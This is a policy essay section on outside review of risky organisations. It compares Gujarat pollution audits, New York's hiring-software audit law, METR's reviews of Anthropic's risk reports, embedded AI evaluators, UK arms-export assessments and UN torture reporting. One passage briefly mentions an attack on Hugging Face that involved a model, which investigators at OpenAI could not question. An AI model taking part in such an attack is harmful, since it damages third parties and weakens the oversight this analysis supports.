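Suppose one developer promises to publish a tier for each model in four risk categories, and another promises to assess its models "as appropriate". Each releases three models without publishing any tiers. The first could face up to $12 million in penalties if a judge counted every missing tier as a separate violation. The second probably committed no violation, although it told the public less from the beginning. The first developer's lawyers would sensibly advise it to delete its promise to publish tiers, which SB 53 allows if it publishes the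 change and a justification within 30 days.

A few parts of the laws discourage vague frameworks. A framework violates SB 53 if it ignores any of the ten required subjects, and a very thin one might not count as describing the developer's approach. Companies also have a reason to make precise promises, since customers, recruits and other governments may want them. But that incentive existed before the law, and when Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks in 2025, the median score was only 18 per cent.

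Nobody has shown that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Researchers could test this by applying the same 65 criteria to the versions developers have published since January 2026 and checking whether "we will" has become "we may". They would need to separate the law's effect from other pressures, because some frameworks had weakened before it took effect.

Regulators can reduce the advantage developers gain from being vague by setting a minimum that every developer must meet. For example, New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require developers to publish a risk rating for each model. A developer that had promised nothing would then have to give the public the same information as one that had promised tiers.

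## Does an outside reviewer make the difference?

Illinois will let large AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in Gujarat, India, have had much the same arrangement since 1996. Economists tested that arrangement by changing who chose and paid the auditors for about half of a group of plants there.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system because government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a certified audit firm every year. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate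 for filing inaccurate reports.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all of them. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only as a formality.

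The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half stayed in the normal system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the terms for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
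- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the normal system, where the auditors had not expected anyone to check their readings. The table compares the two groups at that point. Its first two rows are calculated from the study's estimates.

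| | Normal system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to 5. Assuming auditors never invented violations, about a third of passing readings were false in the normal system, compared with about a twelfth in the reformed one. Auditors in the normal system tended to report readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than one far below the limit.

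About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the normal system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

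The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why those plants made most of the cuts. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits reduced harm where the regulator was likely to act on them.

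### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they could measure only the combined effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with backchecks. Auditors could also take the higher fee and keep inventing figures if nobody checked the readings.

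There are some clues about which parts of the reform mattered. The accuracy bonuses probably made auditors more honest, although the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group but stayed flat in the other. The evidence that backchecks had their own effect is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants in the normal system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked there became more accurate.

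Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the reformed terms. The reform therefore did not work by replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is the best evidence that a reviewer's honesty depends heavily on who hires and checks them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

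### An audit for employers who think they need one

In Gujarat, a plant's products and waste water determined whether it needed an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants, leaves much more to the employer's judgement. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to Langley in *NYC Local Law 144*.

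The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer whose recruiters look at an applicant's score before deciding may conclude that the law doesn't apply, and the employer doesn't have to tell anyone it has done so. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using software that does badly in the audit.

The first large check, *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues (2024), found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 broke the law, because some may have used no such software and others may have decided theirs was exempt.

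The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found 17 in the same group. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. Applicants seldom know that software has screened them, so few can complain.

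The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Washington Legal Foundation was still citing the enforcement gaps in a briefing for employers in August 2026. The city could reduce the problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses screening software and to explain any exemption it claims, so that inspectors have a written claim to check.

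### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI developers have mostly invited their own outside reviewers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and both its access and its findings have varied a good deal.

In its first such review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence from Anthropic, and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

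METR's largest review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

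Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

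METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

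The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but objected to how the company described the speed-up. Nobody who had read only the public report could have made that objection.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

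In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to move faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since helping competitors accelerate could itself be dangerous, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

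The review may have changed Anthropic's formal position. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that in the week METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published. The timing suggests that the review had an effect, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers had other reasons to correct an outdated statement.

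### Checking the promise or checking the risk

Two proposals would make outside review of AI developers more regular. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) suggests that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. For example, if a company promised to test every new model, the reviewer would check its test records to see whether it did. Such a review is relatively easy to do consistently, and it could have settled whether OpenAI assigned the risk tiers missing from its publications. But, as with the Illinois audit, a company with a weak framework could pass.

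*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. These evaluators would examine how the company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models behave as intended. They could therefore find a danger that the framework does not mention. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request, and the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the worst cases would also go to the government.

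Early trials were much smaller. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyse that they had to leave much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, but a company can withdraw such a promise as easily as it can rewrite a safety framework.

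The two proposals work better together. A compliance review gives a court or regulator a clear question to answer, such as whether a test took place. An embedded evaluator can judge whether it was the right test.

### What outside review costs

Expertise is scarcer in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms for a few hundred plants and where audit staff needed only ordinary degrees in engineering, chemistry or biology. Few people outside the leading AI companies can judge how quickly those companies are progressing, and the companies can usually pay them more than outside reviewers can. Lack of money is probably not the main obstacle for METR, whose *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

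Secrets can also leak through an outside reviewer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work on the developer's premises pose less risk of a leak, because sensitive material can stay there. But these evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work. The company could supervise them or bar them from joining a competitor for a time.

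Reviewers can become too close to the companies they review. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. Although METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, it needs Anthropic's permission to review the company again, so its reviews don't fully meet the definition of external verification. Its criticisms of the February and August reports show that it can be frank despite this dependence, though a weaker organisation might not be.

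False assurance may be the most serious drawback of outside review. The outside adviser's careless approval made the Nimrod safety case look sounder than it was. The same could happen with AI if a company advertised a narrow review as proof that its models were safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) avoids this by stating at the start that it is "relatively lightweight" and relies only on Anthropic's own report.

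### Terms for a useful review

The outside reviews described here had very different terms.

| | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the public or regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, normal system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on days fixed in advance | A report to the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The same, with surprise backchecks | A report to the regulator |
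| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | Data on the software's results | A summary that the employer publishes |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic decides whom to admit | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Internal data and staff, unless Anthropic refuses | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its own auditor. Responsible Care's outside certifiers also work for the firms they certify. Assigning AI evaluators at random each year would be wasteful, because they need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has much to learn about a client. A public office could assign a qualified evaluator to each developer for, say, three years, and the developer could object only on the grounds of a specific conflict of interest.

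Developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund to pay evaluators, as the Gujarat plants might have done if the reform had become permanent. The fund should also pay a second team to repeat part of each evaluator's work, checking whether a test took place and whether the evaluator copied the scores correctly. The team could not check a judgement such as METR's estimate of the speed-up in the same way, because nobody knows the true figure.

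Evaluators need the private version of any risk report and the data behind it. Without the private version, METR could not have discovered how much less confident Anthropic was in private than in public that it was below its threshold. A developer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse a request, but the evaluator should be able to disclose the refusal publicly.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it did not do so or redact anything. A veto can mislead the public even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, one of them critical, so the share of critical reviews appears to be 14 per cent instead of 40. The evaluator could correct that impression without revealing technical secrets if it had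 the right to publish a list of all its reviews with a one-line verdict on each.

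## Does it help if outsiders can read the review and challenge it?

Publishing a review costs much less than paying an evaluator to repeat it. If outsiders read the review closely and can object in a forum that can affect the outcome, a government might manage without inspectors. Two kinds of self-review test this idea: the risk assessments governments make before exporting weapons, and their reports on their own human rights records.

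### How much risk is too much?

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, forbids a state to approve an export if it knows someone would use the weapons for genocide, war crimes or similar atrocities. In all other cases, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess for itself whether the weapons would help or harm peace and security, and whether anyone could use them to commit serious violations of human rights law or international humanitarian law (the laws of war). The state must then look for ways to reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

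Governments disagree about what "overriding" means. According to Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, it literally means that the likely harm outweighs the sale's contribution to peace and security. Switzerland refuses a sale if harm is more likely than not, and New Zealand if the risk is "substantial". New Zealand might therefore refuse a sale with a 30 per cent chance of contributing to a war crime, while Switzerland could allow it. A government following the literal reading could approve a sale with a 60 per cent chance if it thought the weapons would stabilise the region.

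Members of the Arms Trade Treaty must report once on how they have implemented it. The Stimson Center's *Reviewing Initial Reports on ATT Implementation* found that 49 of the 63 states whose reports were due by June 2016 had filed one. In 45 of the 46 public reports, the state said it banned every transfer the treaty prohibits, but to say so it only had to tick a box on the standard form.

By March 2019, 69 states had filed reports, and 11 had kept theirs private. Vestner found that only nine of the 58 public reports mentioned any change, made or planned, to national rules. That is weak evidence of neglect, because many European exporters already had similar rules. But most countries' rules set no clear threshold for refusing a sale, and Vestner concluded that verifying what officials did in practice would require confidential information or extensive case studies.

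### A box that nobody filled in

Outsiders saw part of the file on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which is rare. On paper, Britain's rule is stricter than Article 7. The minister must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the items in a serious violation of the laws of war, and is not allowed to weigh that risk against commercial benefits.

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. Some of the air strikes killed many civilians. In October 2016 two guided bombs hit a funeral in the capital, Sana'a, killing 132 people by the UN's count. The British government had decided in December 2015 to keep licensing weapons for the war. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged the decision in court, lost in 2017 and won on appeal in June 2019.

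The appeal centred on a database called the Tracker, in which the Ministry of Defence recorded alleged violations. The appeal judgment, *Campaign Against Arms Trade, R (On the Application Of)* (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019), found that the Tracker had originally included the question "IHL breach?" for each incident. Officials never answered the question and later removed it. The government could not produce any document explaining why.

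Ministers had relied heavily on Saudi assurances and on the training that Britain gave the Saudi air force. The judges asked how a minister could know whether either was working without checking whether violations had continued. They accepted that officials could not settle every case, but held that "at least the attempt had to be made" and that failing to make it was irrational and therefore unlawful.

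The judges otherwise thought well of the government's process, and they stressed that the government could find past violations and still reach more than one conclusion about future risk. Like American judges who review environmental statements, they could demand a better assessment but not a different decision, and CAAT had not asked for more than that.

The government promised the court that, while it prepared a new assessment, it would grant no new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. Within about three months, Truss (2019) had to tell Parliament, in *Arms and Military Equipment Exports to Saudi Arabia*, that the government had broken that promise twice. Defense News' *Britain lifts ban on Saudi weapons exports* reports that work on existing deals also continued, including support for Saudi Arabia's Typhoon and Tornado jets. The ruling therefore interrupted new approvals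 for just over a year but did not ground the aircraft doing the bombing.

### The same answer after more work

The new assessment was much more thorough. A military lawyer, an airman and a specialist on the war examined each incident. If an incident had probably happened, they judged a breach of the laws of war "possible" or "unlikely", or said they had too little information to decide. The government then treated every possible breach as a proven one.

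Truss (2020) announced the result in *Trade Update* that July: the possible breaches were "isolated incidents" that had happened at different times and for different reasons, Saudi Arabia genuinely intended to obey the law, and there was no clear risk. Licensing resumed. The figure in CAAT's *£1.4 billion worth of arms exports licensed to Saudi Arabia* comes from government statistics for the period immediately afterwards. Most of the licences in that figure covered bombs, missiles and countermeasures.

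CAAT sued again and lost on all four grounds. *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT* (Popplewell and Henshaw, 2023) gives an unusually detailed account of the assessment. By October 2019 the Tracker held 486 incidents, and officials considered 331 of them credible. For about half of the credible incidents they attributed to Saudi Arabia, officials lacked the information to judge whether there had been a breach. Among the rest, they rated a breach "unlikely" more than four times as often as "possible".

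The exact numbers are secret, but those ratios allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 credible Saudi incidents, about 50 were impossible to judge, more than 40 were unlikely to be breaches, and fewer than 10 were possible breaches. If possible breaches were as common among the unjudged incidents as among the judged ones, their number would roughly double.

CAAT argued that the government should have asked Saudi Arabia for the missing facts and treated silence as suspicious. The judges replied that a minister could reasonably expect so many requests to harm relations and add little. They also noted that officials had looked for patterns among the incidents they had not judged. That may be a fair reading of the minister's legal duty, but it lets an exporter pass the review with many of the hardest questions unanswered.

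The lawsuit also revealed a disagreement inside the government. In 2021 a Ministry of Defence panel reported that it saw no meaningful pattern in the possible breaches. The head of the Foreign Office's export team replied that some of this reasoning was a bit circular, and paraphrased it as "it's not a pattern because it's what we would expect". The ministry answered that most mistakes in an air war involve the same few legal rules, so breaking the same rule twice does not show a common cause. The law required only that this answer be rational, and the judges found that it was.

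CAAT's lawyers had to argue that there was a pattern without knowing which incidents the government had counted as possible breaches. Special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a party in secret hearings, could see the full file. Their lead counsel did not criticise its analysis of patterns, which is some evidence that the analysis was sound. The public has to trust that it was. A minister told Parliament that he could not discuss individual assessments because some of the information was confidential (House of Commons' *Sale of Arms* (2020)). CAAT decided not to appeal and could publish the decision paper only with redactions.

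The litigation delayed some licences and clearly improved the review, but it did not change the government's conclusion. Officials even became more confident, calling the decision "less finely balanced than before". There is also no sign that the litigation reduced harm. Credible allegations against the coalition had fallen significantly since 2015, but mostly before the 2019 ruling.

### When the review finds a risk and the sale continues

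In 2024 the same system produced the opposite finding about Israel. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025) describes how officials concluded in June that Israel was committed to obeying the laws of war in Gaza, then changed their minds in July, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians. The Foreign Secretary advised that a "clear risk" was the only possible conclusion.

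In September the government suspended 30 export licences, so in this case a self-administered review led a state to restrict sales to a friendly country. The cause is less certain, because a lawsuit by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, was due for a hearing in October, and a general election in July had brought a new party to power.

The government made one large exception, for parts for the F-35 fighter. Britain makes essential parts for the plane, and many of them go into a shared pool of spares that Israel can draw from. The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 fleet, on which NATO depends. Britain therefore kept supplying the pool, although in principle it stopped sending parts it could identify as bound for Israel.

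Al-Haq challenged the exception, and in June 2025 the High Court refused to let the case proceed. To decide it, the judges would have had to interpret treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law and rule on Israel's conduct in Gaza. One dispute was about Article 7. The government read it as allowing the benefits to peace and security to outweigh the risk of violations, while Al-Haq read it as banning any transfer that would more likely than not lead to violations. The International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* quotes the judges as calling the issue "a matter for the executive, which is democratically accountable to parliament".

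Al-Haq's attempt to appeal failed that November. According to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), two of Al-Haq's three remaining arguments failed because the minister had not claimed to be applying the export criteria when he made the exception.

Together, the Saudi and Israeli cases give ministers an odd incentive to set the criteria aside openly. Campaigners can take a minister to court if he claims to follow the criteria but does so irrationally, whereas a court has much less to examine if he says he is making an exception. Making an exception does hurt him politically, since he has to announce it to Parliament and defend it there. Parliament may be the right place to weigh NATO's defences against the risk of war crimes in Gaza, but MPs had no access to the secret evidence about why Britain could not cut off Israel alone.

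### Reports on torture

Courts play a much smaller part in the reports that states write under human rights treaties. A state that joins the UN Convention against Torture must report on its own conduct within a year and then every four years. Ten independent experts read the report and question the government's delegation in public. Campaign groups can send the experts "shadow reports" that contradict the official one. The experts then publish recommendations but cannot punish a state that ignores them.

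Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, built a dataset of states' reports to the UN Committee Against Torture and compared it with measures of how widespread torture was in each country. They found that taking part in reporting and review was associated with less torture. They argue that the process informs people at home, who then put pressure on the government, and cite shadow reports, press coverage and legislative activity on torture as evidence.

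A government might report, for example, that it trains its police in the law. Local lawyers send the experts a list of deaths in custody, and an expert asks the government's delegation about them. A newspaper prints the exchange, and an opposition politician uses it to demand a new law. The experts have no power over the police, but they got a public answer that the lawyers could not have got on their own.

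In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons documented other ways reporting could help. Officials may absorb the experts' standards by discussing them, ministries learn to collect data they previously lacked, and the experts' comments make vague treaty duties more precise. These effects do not depend on fear of punishment and resemble the routines and growing capacity that Chayes and Chayes emphasise.

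Reporting may be a result of reform rather than its cause. A new democratic government may stop torturing prisoners and submit its predecessor's overdue reports in the same year. Comparing each country with its own past does not solve this problem, because the government has changed. Evidence that improvements regularly follow a review, and do not begin before the report, would be more convincing.

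Many reports are also late. Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief, reported in 2012 that only 16 per cent of the reports due in 2010 and 2011 had reached the human rights treaty committees on time, and only about a third within a year of the deadline. Other reports list a country's laws but contain little about what happens in its police cells. A late or empty report gives journalists and legislators nothing to use, although the experts can question a government about what it left out.

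Measurement errors could hide a benefit as well as create the appearance of one. Torturers work in secret, so closer scrutiny tends to uncover more cases. A country may therefore look worse just as its police begin to behave better. Reporting probably does some good where journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians are free to use it. The evidence that reporting causes the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the American toxic-chemical planning laws, where the state chose which plants had to take part.

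### Readers who know something

Survivors of torture and their relatives can contradict an official report without seeing a government file, and so can witnesses to air strikes. In the Saudi case, Etherton and colleagues observed that the campaigners and the UN could often establish what had happened, while the government's secret information could help explain why. CAAT could challenge the official assessment because investigators in Yemen had interviewed survivors and collected bomb fragments.

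A dangerous experiment or an AI model's hidden ability usually has no such witnesses until something goes wrong. Outsiders could spot OpenAI's missing risk tiers from public documents, but METR needed Anthropic's private risk report to judge the public one. The human rights results therefore apply much better to broken promises and missing documents than to wrong technical judgements. They hardly apply to weapons reviews, which governments keep secret.

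| | What outsiders can read | Who wants to read it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for Saudi Arabia | A redacted decision paper, released during a lawsuit | Campaigners with evidence from Yemen | Judges, who can order a new assessment |
| F-35 parts | Ministers' statements and the open court papers | Campaigners | Parliament, since the courts declined |
| Torture reports | The full report | Experts, local groups and journalists | Legislatures, prompted by the experts' questions |
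| Biological weapons returns | About a third of the returns | Very few officials | The Security Council, where five states have a veto |

Filing more documents is not enough if hardly anyone reads them, as with the biological weapons returns. A readable review also has to contain claims that somebody could prove wrong. Britain could have published each year how many incidents it placed in each category. These totals, like totals for weapons reviews, would have revealed few secrets. Readers could then have asked why half of the credible Saudi cases remained unjudged, and whether that share was shrinking.

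Outsiders who read the review also need a motive and enough money to persist. CAAT spent three and a half years on its first case, and Saudi Argabia went on receiving British weapons throughout. A court that rules after delivery can improve only later assessments. A small parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the full file before the minister approves a sensitive arms sale, and could have the power to delay the licence until officials answer its questions. Its members would notice a skipped question as easily as the judges did, and they could also ask whether the answers officials gave were right.
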